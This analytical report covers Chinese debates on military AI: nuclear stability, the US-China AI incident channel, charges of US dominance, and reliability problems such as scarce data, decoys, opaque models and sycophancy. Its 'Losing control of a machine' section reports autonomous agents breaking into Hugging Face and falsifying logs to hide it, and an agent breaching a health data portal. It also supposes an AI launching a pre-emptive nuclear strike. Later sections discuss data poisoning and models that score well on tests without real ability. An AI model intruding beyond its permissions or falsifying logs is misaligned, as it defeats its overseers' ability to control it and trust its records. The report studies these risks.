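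AI might also help the weaker side more than the stronger. Authors in the bibliography expect it to protect command networks from hacking and jamming, restore communications after an attack, and make nuclear delivery systems harder to jam or deceive. A country with few weapons gains a lot from each one that survives and reaches its target. Su and Yuan add that faster analysis of warning data would help a country with a small arsenal by making it more confident that it could respond in time. This benefit depends on the system being reliable, because an overconfident early warning would have the opposite effect.

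A third group thinks that AI will hardly affect nuclear stability, at least for now. They argue that finding another major power's weapons is much harder in practice than in theory, that better surveillance would not fundamentally change how many weapons survive a first strike, and that AI has little effect on whether missiles get through defences. They conclude that no major power would have a reason to strike first. This argument is plausible for submarines in deep water but less so for mobile launchers on land. It also assumes that leaders judge their own vulnerability accurately, and CSET's finding about overestimated American capabilities gives some reason to doubt that.

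Some sceptics doubt that armies will adopt AI quickly enough to cause accidental escalation or loss of control. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues report that these sceptics point to officers' distrust of AI, conservative military culture, and safety approvals that can take more than a year in the US armed forces. They also report the opposite worry, that fear of losing an arms race will push governments to relax their safety limits and accept untested weapons. They observe that both sides argue mostly from security theory and lack empirical research. The same criticism applies to nearly everything written on the subject, in China or elsewhere, because no AI-driven crisis between nuclear powers has yet taken place.

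### Losing control of a machine

The Chinese word 失控, "loss of control", can refer to a crisis or to an AI system, and the two senses are easily confused. In the encounter at the reef, both vessels followed their programming, but the governments lost control of the crisis. A government loses control of an AI system when the system does something its operators did not intend and perhaps cannot stop.

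Accidental escalation and loss of control call for different remedies. Slower rules of engagement and a hotline may help in an escalating crisis, while the risk of losing control of a system calls for testing, containment and a reliable way to shut it down. A shutdown switch could not have prevented the shot at the reef, which came four seconds before the operator's first alert.

China's government already had runaway systems in mind when it included "evolution" in its five-part test. The writers Bresnick surveyed also fear that systems nobody can fully explain, including systems connected with nuclear command, could behave unexpectedly. One author in the bibliography goes much further, writing that an AI might decide to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike if it identified a chance of eventual superiority. To do so, the system would need authority or access that no nuclear state is known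 to have given an AI, and it would have to pursue victory in a way its owners had not approved.

Less dramatic losses of control have already happened outside the armed forces. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both cases.

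Neither incident caused an international crisis, but a similar one could. Suppose that an American company's agents broke into a PLA logistics network during a stand-off over Taiwan. Chinese officers would see an intrusion from the United States, with false logs to conceal it. The company might not yet know what its agents had done, and if Washington called the intrusion an accident, Beijing would have little reason to believe it. The accident would then have sent the crisis out of control. The same could happen if a Chinese company's agents broke into an American military network.

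### The nuclear statement and the incident channel

Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues suggested in 2023 that China and the United States could agree not to hand nuclear command and control to AI. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed on something narrower, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI.

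The Lima statement is valuable because it concerns the use of nuclear weapons, the decision on which Chinese experts most agree. But it is a political commitment with no means of verification, and it does not cover the steps that come before the decision. A president who ordered a launch after a false AI warning would still comply with it. The statement also leaves out AI in conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues had criticised an earlier American promise on nuclear launches for ignoring AI upgrades to aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs. The Lima statement ignores them too, for both Chinese and American aircraft.

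Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI and trade in New York on 20 September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Five days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. The US version uses "super intelligence" and the Chinese version uses AI.

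According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the White House did not say when the agreed channel would start operating, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Bessent said future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue while insisting that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

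American experts who spoke to VOA expected the channel to deal with accidents such as an AI agent entering foreign networks or an AI cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

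This kind of channel is better suited to runaway agents than to military crises. Economic officials lead the dialogue, and neither government has said whether a shot from an unmanned vessel would count as an AI incident. A telephone call could not have prevented the shot at the reef, but it could have helped in the minutes afterwards, when the American commander was deciding whether to attack the mother ship, if China had been willing to call and the United States had believed its explanation. A government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to blame a software error. Evidence such as the vessel's logs would make the explanation more convincing, but would also reveal how the weapon works.

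On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and keep "human judgment firmly in command". He expected Trump and Xi to advance it in Shenzhen the following week, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November and were preparing it through their existing trade consultations. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next") that the talks turn to what developers must do before they release a system. That would address one source of runaway agents but leave the rules for armed vessels to the two militaries.

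## The charge that United States dominance is the main danger

The incident channel of September 2026 treats AI accidents as a problem that China and the United States share. Many Chinese officials and scholars put most of the blame on one side. In their view, military AI is dangerous chiefly because Washington wants absolute military superiority, which forces other countries to race. Different writers supply different parts of the argument, which runs as follows:

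1. The United States leads in military AI and means to stay ahead.
2. It presses its technology companies to give the armed forces unrestricted use of their models.
3. It uses those models in wars against weaker states.
4. It denies its rivals the advanced chips they need to keep up.
5. China must therefore catch up, because a country that stays behind is at the leader's mercy.

Ding and Jiang (2025) write in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* that Washington is putting AI into both conventional and nuclear forces to preserve its hegemony, and that the resulting arms race would make the technology harder to control. They conclude that China must strengthen its own capacity for intelligentized warfare while promoting an international code of conduct.

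A Chinese-language paper from Tsinghua University's security centre argues that Washington uses NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and the Quad (with Japan, India and Australia) to pull its allies into a new round of military competition. *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) quotes a blunter statement by Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, at a conference in Malaysia: "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance."

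### Jiang Bin's answer

The defence ministry made the charge on 11 March 2026, when a reporter asked Jiang Bin about the US military's extensive use of AI tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The reporter also asked about reports that the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI.

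In his reply, which the ministry posted as a bilingual text on its WeChat account, Jiang objected to the unrestricted military application of AI, to its use to violate other nations' sovereignty, to letting it "excessively affect war decisions", and to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He said these choices erode ethical restraints and accountability in war and risk "technological runaway", which could one day make the dystopia of *The Terminator* real. He added that China believes "human primacy must be upheld in military applications of AI" and opposes using a lead in the technology to pursue "absolute military dominance".

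Jiang did not name the US government, Venezuela or Iran in his answer. The accusations were in the question, and his only American reference was to the film. He spoke in general terms, so his criticisms would apply equally to the same conduct by the PLA.

The Chinese and English versions differ in two places. Only the English has the sentence requiring all relevant weapon systems to be under human control. This difference is easy to overstate, because Wu Qian had said in Chinese, in a November 2023 answer on the same subject, that such systems must always remain under human control.

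The more important difference is that the Chinese has 霸权, "hegemony", where the English has "dominance". China's 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI had used a more neutral word, 优势 or "advantage", in its Chinese text. A rule against seeking absolute advantage could restrict the PLA, whereas a rule against seeking hegemony restricts only others in Beijing's view, because China's leaders have said for decades that China never seeks hegemony.

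### A rival that is also a model

Chinese interest in American military AI is much older than this dispute. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) covers all 140 articles in China's largest academic database that were published between 1988 and 2022 and had both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Zeng used software to count words and map which ones appeared together. Most of the authors worked for military institutes, universities and companies.

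Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. Zeng finds that the articles treat the country as a benchmark for China's progress, a model to copy and a source of anxiety. The authors mostly want China to catch up with the United States rather than overtake it.

The timing supports him, because Chinese authors wrote little on the subject until 2015 and 2016, just after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to preserve the American lead with technologies such as AI. Then the program AlphaGo beat a leading Go player, and the White House published two reports on AI. In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national AI plan that some foreign analysts found strikingly similar to the American one. Wang Li, who worked for a state defence-electronics company, wrote that year that "being backward means being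 under the control of others". Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University had warned in 2016 that a country that fell behind in intelligentization might never catch up, because it might not have time in a war.

This is good evidence that the American lead pushed China to act, but it doesn't show that the authors thought American aims were the danger. Many admired the American programmes and recommended copying them, which suggests they feared weakness more than they objected on moral grounds. AlphaGo was a civilian program from a London laboratory owned by Google, and it would have alarmed Chinese officers whatever the Pentagon intended.

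Zeng's sample is likely to overrepresent enthusiasts because it consists of articles with both words in the title, and it ends before the disputes of 2026. Zeng himself says the articles don't represent the PLA's official position.

### Huang Zhong on power and intervention

Huang Zhong (2020), a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, gives a fuller theory of the anti-hegemonic case in *智能武器：国际权力斗争的新动力* ("Intelligent weapons: a new driver of international power struggle"). He compares intelligent weapons to the engine or electricity. He thinks they will change how states fight and compete, whereas a new tank or aircraft would only add to their equipment.

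He starts from the security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Intelligent weapons worsen it because nobody knows their full potential, the rules are unsettled, and it is hard to tell whether a system is for attack or defence. He concludes that a new arms race is unavoidable and has already begun.

He argues that Western governments have an interest in spreading their liberal order and in using foreign wars to distract from economic crises at home. Because drones make war less expensive and reduce Western casualties, he says, poorer and weaker states face more intervention, along with automated propaganda meant to bring down their governments.

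The United States restricts Chinese students' visas and may send more unmanned ships and aircraft into the South and East China Seas. Huang notes that China's seizure of an American underwater drone damaged relations much less than the earlier collision of Chinese and American military aircraft did.

His point about casualties is plausible, though he offers no evidence that Western governments start wars to distract their voters. The point about money is shakier. He cites a price of about $1,000 for a good drone, but also reports that the Pentagon planned to buy 3,447 unmanned systems in 2019 for $9.39 billion:

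9,390,000,000 ÷ 3,447 ≈ $2.7 million each

An average can cover a wide range, but powerful states don't fight mainly with $1,000 drones. Cheap drones also help weaker forces, and Huang himself describes how Islamic State built its own from commercial parts.

The larger problem is that he discusses American and Russian weapons in some detail but mentions Chinese intelligent weapons only as something that Washington regards as a challenge. Yet if nobody can tell whether an American drone swarm is defensive, the same is true of a Chinese one, so the security dilemma works in both directions.

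### How much of the charge is documented

The US demand on companies is the best-documented part of the charge. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, issued an AI strategy that requires "any lawful use" language in the department's contracts for AI services (Defense One, 2026). When Anthropic refused such terms, the Pentagon blacklisted the company, according to the AFP report in The Express Tribune's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026). On 1 May the department announced that eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reproduces those terms.

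"Unrestricted" is still too strong a word, because the contract language removes limits set by a company and leaves those set by law. But no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include operating one. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy adds a further limit by requiring senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, though a future secretary could rewrite it.

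The evidence on Venezuela and Iran is weaker. *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026), a China Daily article, cites Western media reports that the US military used Anthropic's model for "key operational support". That phrase could cover summarising intercepted messages or choosing targets. Only choosing targets would come close to letting algorithms decide who dies, and even then a person might have approved each strike.

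In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, openly defended the chip controls as a way to keep the American lead, as Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* reported. But the controls are a poor explanation of why China joined the race, because the first sweeping ones on advanced chips date from October 2022, five years after the State Council's plan and Xi's call to accelerate military intelligentization. The controls may have made China more determined, but only the American lead came early enough to have started the race.

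American practice is also contested at home. A California judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon from labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to a news digest from Best Practice AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* to regulate the Pentagon's use of AI. The bill may not pass, but the contracts, the lawsuit and the bill are all public.

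The United States is more open than China about its military AI, which skews the comparison. The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*, a Bloomberg report, notes that it is unclear which AI models the PLA uses. A tally of documented misconduct will therefore make the United States look worse even if the two armed forces behave identically. Secrecy does not account for every difference, however, since the United States has fought several wars in recent decades and China has not fought a major one since 1979.

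### The same argument in Washington

American officials justify adopting military AI quickly by pointing to China and other adversaries. The January strategy, quoted in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, calls AI adoption a race in which the US military "must build on its lead over our adversaries". Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its operators intend. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth counts testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks".

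US calls to win in AI predate Hegseth. In 2021 a US national commission on AI wrote that "we must win the AI competition", as *Artificial Intelligence Technology and China's Defense System* notes. American analysts continue to give reasons for pursuing that goal, some of them good. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by three CSET researchers, describes China's rapid push to integrate AI into its military and what it means for US security.

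Each side thus cites the other's programme as the reason for its own. Zeng found that American politicians and newspapers often claim China is winning or has already won, while the Chinese articles describe China as lagging behind. These beliefs lead both countries to spend more.

Mistakes of this kind can produce a race in which nobody wants superiority. Suppose two states have 100 armed drones each, and each wants only to match the other but overestimates the other's fleet by 20 percent. The first state builds up to 120. The second sees what it takes to be 144 and builds up to that, and the first then aims for 173:

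100 × 1.2 = 120; 120 × 1.2 = 144; 144 × 1.2 ≈ 173

An arms race therefore does not prove that any participant seeks dominance. Hegseth's statements are better evidence of American intentions, and they strengthen the Chinese case considerably. By putting speed ahead of alignment, he comes close to accepting the risk that Jiang Bin calls technological runaway.

It is also fair to ask more of the leading state, because it gives up part of its margin if it slows down, while a state that is behind may lose any chance of defending itself. But this argument weakens as the gap closes, and Huang already thought in 2020 that Chinese AI was, overall, not far behind the West's.

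### What follows for China

China's official position includes demands that apply to China as much as to the United States. In the 2025 UN submission, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated its 2021 call for states not to seek absolute military advantage. The 2021 paper had also asked them to "enhance self-restraint" in AI research and development. It is unclear what these demands require. Neither specifies a weapon that China would give up or a level of capability at which it would stop.

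The argument for catching up has the same omission, because it doesn't settle what China should do once it draws level. In *AI Empowerment of National Security*, Zhu Qichao, who reviewed Scharre's book, quotes Xi's instruction to "face the gaps squarely" and redouble efforts. A country that is behind can follow this advice for years without deciding what comes next. Some writers have decided that China should take the lead. China Policy's *military AI key to future wars* reports that an expert in Study Times, a Party newspaper, urged China to "overtake on the bend" in international defence competition. If China did so, the United States could make the same charge of dominance against it.

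Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, call Beijing's criticism of American battlefield AI "ultimately hypocritical", because PLA commentary promotes AI for faster decisions and better coordination. They expect the PLA to use AI in future conflicts. Their judgment is a little harsh on Jiang, who objected to excessive and unrestricted use, and the PLA authors who promote AI also insist on human supervision. Hypocrisy would not make the criticism false. But for American dominance to be the *main* danger, China's own programme must be much less dangerous, which nobody outside the PLA can check.

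### Chinese authors who include China in the problem

Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, comes closest to rejecting the charge. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) writes that neither country is willing to appear weak, so both could "win the race but lose security". He sees the rivalry as more than a security dilemma, because each country hopes the technology will change the status quo in its favour. On this view, China is an ambitious competitor that shares responsibility for the race, and American restraint alone would not end it.

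In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University traces the two countries' mutual suspicion partly to Chinese policy. She writes that the industrial plan "Made in China 2025", the Belt and Road Initiative and heavy investment in high technology prompted American reactions. These are economic programmes, so she concedes less than Qi does about weapons. Both wrote in English, and authors may present a more balanced case to foreigners than to colleagues at home.

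Li Hao and Du Yanbo's warning is especially useful because it appeared in a Chinese military magazine in 2022. Zeng quotes them as saying that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI and "maximized imagination" would harm the PLA's modernisation. They feared that adopting AI would bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The danger they describe comes from the PLA's own reforms, though their concern is with military performance, not ethics or peace. Zeng says such caution is rare among the 140 articles.

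Qi's proposals would also place a burden on China. He wants the two countries to exchange a short set of facts during an AI incident: when it happened, which sector it affected, how sure each side is about who caused it, whether someone may have faked the signals, and what has been done to contain it. If a Chinese system failed, Beijing would have to give Washington those details during the crisis.

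## Whether military AI is reliable enough to trust

Many Chinese engineers and officers who write about the faults of military AI share Li Hao and Du Yanbo's fear that badly understood AI would disrupt the PLA. They describe systems that learn from the wrong data, mistake decoys for guns, reach conclusions nobody can explain, and may behave differently in combat than in tests. Most of them want the PLA to have military AI but think it does not yet work well enough.

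### The CSET study

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the CSET study of technological obstacles, Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discuss what is holding military AI back. Authors at the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at non-PLA universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 give no affiliation. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies, so the articles are mostly by insiders and for insiders.

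Bresnick sorts their doubts about current AI under six headings:

- Explainability: people cannot follow how a system reached its answer. One article calls this a main bottleneck for the whole technology.
- Predictability: people cannot foresee what a system will do, which makes accidents more likely.
- Reliability: a system does not perform consistently, and unreliable weapons could raise the chance of war between great powers.
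- Robustness and security: a system fails when conditions change or an enemy interferes with it.
- Controllability: people may not be able to direct or restrain a system completely.
- Bias: a system makes lopsided errors, especially in recognising images.

Most writers who discuss these shortcomings question whether anyone can yet use AI both responsibly and effectively in war. They still favour developing it, because they think it offers the PLA its best chance of winning. A group at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military intelligentization was "still in its infancy", though Bresnick suspects this is an exaggeration.

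The study shows what these experts say to each other. Given the secrecy, this may differ from the state of the PLA's technology. Criticising the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treats a recommendation as a sign that its author sees a weakness. That is reasonable, but an engineer who calls for research into better sensors may simply be seeking a grant.

He found the articles using seven pairs of search terms. Six combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, and the seventh combined AI with "weapon", so the search could easily have missed a paper on radar recognition whose title and abstract mentioned none of these. He also attributes most concerns to "some" or "several" authors without counting them, so the study is much better at showing which worries exist than how common they are. The sample ends a month after the release of ChatGPT, so it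 is of little use for studying the concerns about language models that now appear in PLA Daily.

Single papers are even easier to misread. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, including one from Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 percent in Hong Kong the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* examined the journal paper behind the story and found that it was vague and badly written, involved no military AI and included no experiment on Baidu's model.

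### Too little data, and some of it false

A system that recognises vehicles learns from correctly labelled examples. Several writers in the CSET study think the PLA has too few such examples. China has no recent war to draw on, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complain that staff still write some military data on paper and seldom digitise it, which introduces errors and stops other units from training their systems on it. Others say the PLA keeps poor track of the data it has.

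Even a war would solve only part of this problem. Some authors point out that confusion and enemy deception make battle data hard to label. For example, if a missile destroys a wooden decoy and an analyst labels the picture as a real rocket launcher, the next version of the software will learn to identify wooden decoys as launchers.

These writers propose several ways around the shortage of data. The PLA could record its own data more carefully, or hire commercial firms that are good at processing it. Engineers could generate artificial data in simulations, or use "transfer learning", in which a system first learns from plentiful data on a similar problem. An image-recognition system might train on a million pictures of civilian lorries and then need only a few hundred of army trucks. Engineers could also give the system human knowledge directly through "knowledge graphs", which record how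 things are related, such as which radar normally travels with which launcher.

These standard techniques should help with equipment whose appearance the PLA already knows. They help less with an enemy who does something new, because a simulation contains only the behaviour its designers thought of. Some writers doubt that data can ever give a weapon anything like combat experience.

PLA Daily has also taken up the subject. Lim counted nine articles in 2018 that linked AI to the quality or management of data, 77 in 2025 and another 71 in the first half of 2026. One warned that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets. Another described a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a system trained on a narrow set of examples does well in evaluation but is not very capable.

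The newspaper also mentions fabricated data more often. The term appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025 the CMC issued disciplinary regulations that warned against "fabricated training results". But Lim found no article about what happens when officers, frightened by the purges, exaggerate their units' readiness and an AI system then learns from their reports. He cannot tell whether PLA authors have overlooked this risk or can't publish anything about it.

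Dishonest reporting is a bigger problem for some military AI systems than for others. Lim notes that a program that advises commanders using readiness, supply and personnel reports will base its advice on any lies in them. A program that identifies submarines from sonar doesn't have this problem, or at least not in the same way.

Senior officers still ask for more data. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal *China Military Science* in August 2026 that the PLA must collect enormous amounts of combat data and use AI to automate decisions in real time. Collecting more reports will not improve those decisions if some of the reports are false.

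### What 99 percent accuracy means

A recognition system can also be very accurate in tests and still, with no fault in the software, be wrong about most of the vehicles it labels military in use. In an invented example, a system sorts 100,000 vehicles into military and civilian, and is right 99 percent of the time about each kind. If one vehicle in 1,000 is military, the system correctly labels 99 of the 100 military vehicles, but it also labels 999 civilian vehicles as military. About nine in ten of the vehicles it labels military are therefore civilian.

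| | The system flags it as military | The system passes it as civilian |
|---|---|---|
| 100 military vehicles | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 civilian vehicles | 999 | 98,901 |

The system flags 1,098 vehicles, but only 99 of them are military:

99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09

About 9 percent of the vehicles the system flags are military, so a weapon that attacked all of them would hit about ten civilian vehicles for each military one.

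Engineers could easily miss this. If they test the system on 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, and it flags 990 of the military ones and 10 of the civilian ones, 99 percent of its flags are correct. That figure is accurate for a test in which half the vehicles are military, but they can infer very little from it about a region where almost none are.

A second sensor would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If it was also right 99 percent of the time, it would clear all but about 10 of the 999 flagged civilian vehicles and confirm 98 of the 99 military ones, so about 91 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. But a lorry that looks like an army truck to one camera will probably look like one to another. A simpler solution is to use the weapon only where most vehicles are military, such as a stretch of front line that civilians have left.

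### Deceiving the machine

Enemies will try to make a recognition system err more often. Chinese writers covered by the CSET study worry about "adversarial samples", which are inputs altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer, and about poisoned training data, which plants the error before the system is used. Poisoning is harder to deal with in the field. A crew that spots a decoy can ignore it, but a model trained on corrupted examples may pass its tests and then fail months later without the crew knowing why.

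Bresnick also reports that an army often can't tell whether an enemy has already got into its networks, which makes even a sound system hard to trust. Some authors add that larger collections of data are harder to protect, so gathering more data to make up for a shortage makes this problem worse.

They recommend "zero-trust" networks, which verify every user and device each time, even those already inside, and networks that keep working after losing some parts. They also suggest software that searches for weak points. Others want to store data on a blockchain, a shared record that makes later tampering easy to detect, but this would not reveal that a picture had shown a decoy from the start.

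The PLA is also preparing to deceive other countries' AI systems. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes what PLA authors call "counter-AI warfare". In May 2025 PLA Daily argued that the surest way to defeat an intelligent enemy is to attack its data, algorithms and computing power at the same time.

In a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Red Force used decoy guns and false signatures to draw fire from the Blue Force, which plays the enemy. Blue appeared to wipe out Red's artillery, but it had fired at the decoys and revealed where its own guns were. By the time exercise control called a halt, more than half of Blue's firing units had been destroyed. The Red commander's later account shows that the deception worked, but not how much of the mistake was the AI's, since human gunners have long fired at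 dummy guns too.

Such training should also teach the PLA about its own weaknesses. Defense One reports that an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills in August 2023 for pilots to tell apart. A 2024 study proposed a way for unmanned underwater vehicles to detect and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. Chinese companies also sell relevant tools. A RealAI product generates test cases designed to fool a model and measures how well the model handles them. Defense One points out that anyone who uses such tools for defence also learns how to attack.

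None of the ideas in Defense One's account deals with what a deceived weapon hits instead. A decoy that draws a missile across an empty desert does no harm, but the same trick near a town could send the missile into a bus. This research may make the PLA's own recognition systems better at the legal task of distinction and its opponents' systems worse at it.

### Opaque models and the limits of testing

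Many of the systems that worry Chinese authors are neural networks, which produce answers from a vast number of numerical settings instead of rules a person can read. In August 2025 researchers in the CMC's Joint Staff Department published an article on the uses and pitfalls of military AI. According to Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, they wrote that there was a "trust crisis" because nobody can see how the algorithms reach their decisions. They also mentioned the inertia of a "traditional" military system. Colville warns that the PLA may have published the article as a signal or to mislead. But engineers had been making the same complaint in obscure journals for years, so a deception seems unlikely to have been worth the effort.

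An explanation would be useful to a system's developers. If a recognition system mistakes an ambulance for an ammunition truck, they need to know whether it reacted to the vehicle's shape or to the army convoy around it, because each problem needs a different fix. An explanation would be less useful to an officer with ten seconds to decide. He could read a short one but could hardly check it, and a convincing explanation for a wrong answer might be worse than no explanation.

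If people can't see why a system works, they have to rely on testing it. Some of the authors in the CSET study think that full testing is impossible because future battles are too varied. A rough calculation supports them. If ten conditions matter, such as light, weather and terrain, and each has only five settings, the number of combinations is:

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

Testers must choose a small sample of possible situations, and an enemy will look for the ones they left out. According to the paper, trials are also expensive and sometimes dangerous, and it is hard to measure how "intelligent" a system is.

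They also say that the PLA's standards are inadequate. Developers were building unmanned boats and underwater vehicles without robust standards, and different systems could not easily work together. The proposed remedies include:

- common standards for testing swarms, weapons and teams of people and machines
- standard sets of data for evaluating AI-enabled missiles
- better simulations of algorithms and weapons
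- dedicated test facilities for unmanned equipment
- tests of each component, followed by tests of the components working together

The last proposal is probably the most important, because a drone that flies safely by itself may still work badly in a swarm, for instance if every drone picks the same target. Standard data allows a fair comparison between two missiles, but developers who know what is in it can build a missile that does well only on that data, which is the "high score, low ability" trap again. Testers would need to keep some of the data secret from the developers.

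How the PLA tests its weapons in practice is much less clear. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, found no public PLA policy or official statement on the subject. She feared that the urge to surpass the United States would lead the PLA to neglect safety and testing, though she was encouraged that some Chinese military scientists had begun to take these risks seriously. She also noted that an enemy could manipulate a weapon that keeps learning in the field.

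### Too little trust and too much

Soldiers can trust a machine too much or too little. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, PLA Daily complained on 18 May 2026 that some units had little trust in their new equipment and worked poorly with it, and that some prized the equipment so much that they kept it in storage. PLA Daily warned that even the most advanced weapon is useless if nobody can operate it.

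The PLA Daily article did not name the units or say how many there were. It covered new equipment in general, including unmanned and intelligent systems, so it is not evidence about AI alone. A unit may also leave an expensive drone unused because nobody wants to be blamed for crashing it. Whatever the reason, the article called for commanders to study the technology and use it more boldly in realistic training.

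In April 2025 the newspaper had warned of the opposite mistake, that commanders might come to depend on technology and so magnify the biases in its training data. Researchers call accepting a machine's answer too readily "automation bias". According to Defense One, the proposed remedy is to add deception to simulations and run war games in which officers practise spotting bad advice. Instructors can then see when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm and ask why.

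This is a sensible method, and better than telling officers to be careful. To work properly, it would also have to record the good advice that officers reject, because an officer who overrides the machine every time will catch all its errors but get no benefit from it.

Language models bring a subtler risk because they can adapt to their users. On 9 June 2026 PLA Daily called AI sycophancy a "severe threat", far more dangerous in military affairs than in daily life. Liu reports that the article attributed sycophancy to the way developers train these models and to the human feedback the models receive. Developers commonly adjust a model according to how people rate its answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The article warned that sycophancy would create "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what supports the choice he has already made. It predicted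 that the effect would reach command, intelligence assessment and war games, and would cause miscalculations, losses and collateral damage.

The newspaper also proposed remedies, which AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento* summarises in Italian ("China: alarm over sycophantic AI in the theatre of combat"):

- Before the PLA deploys a model, developers should train it against sycophancy and test whether it sticks to the facts under pressure.
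- A model that advises on command or intelligence should state its main assumptions, the evidence against its conclusion, the alternatives and the risks, and give evidence that staff can verify.
- Units should routinely compare several models, run war games against an opponent, and keep people in supervision.

If a commander asked a model to confirm that an enemy brigade will withdraw tonight, a sycophantic model would give only reasons to think so. A model that followed these rules would also have to mention evidence against a withdrawal, such as the fuel convoy that reached the brigade this morning.

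Outside China, the Dutch researcher Jonathan Kwik had examined the same concern a year earlier in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025). According to the Asser Institute's summary, he recommended better design and better training for users. PLA Daily's list of remedies is broadly similar.

The requirement to show contrary evidence is the best item on that list, because staff can check whether a model has met it. Comparing several models is a weaker safeguard, because if they were trained on similar data and feedback, they may all be biased towards the commander's view in the same way. Human supervision is weaker still when the supervisor wants the model to agree.

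Human staff may also tell their superiors what they want to hear, as Lim's frightened officers do, and a model's objections will not help if a staff officer removes them from the briefing.

### Whether the research serves restraint or effectiveness

Most of this research aims to make weapons effective. The writers covered by the CSET study worry that untrustworthy AI will hit friendly forces, lose battles and sit unused because soldiers don't trust it, as well as kill civilians and start or escalate wars. Nearly all of these concerns would give an army reason to study reliability even if it had no interest in law or ethics.

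Even so, the two aims overlap considerably. In the illustration with 100,000 vehicles, the army that attacks every flagged vehicle wastes 999 of its 1,098 munitions, so it has a strong military reason to stop hitting civilians. Tests that expose a weapon's faults before a war and training that teaches officers when to distrust a machine also serve both aims. The PLA also has the political motive that Metcalf identified, since the Party can't control weapons that behave unpredictably.

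Restraint and military effectiveness can conflict when the army has to choose between different errors. Suppose engineers adjust the recogniser so that it wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of civilian vehicles but catches only 80 percent of military ones. It now flags about 100 civilian vehicles instead of 999, and 80 military ones instead of 99. The stricter setting is clearly better for restraint, but a commander with plenty of cheap drones may reject it if he fears that the 19 extra trucks it misses will carry shells to the guns firing at his men. Better technology would make the choice less painful, but someone would still have to decide which errors to accept.

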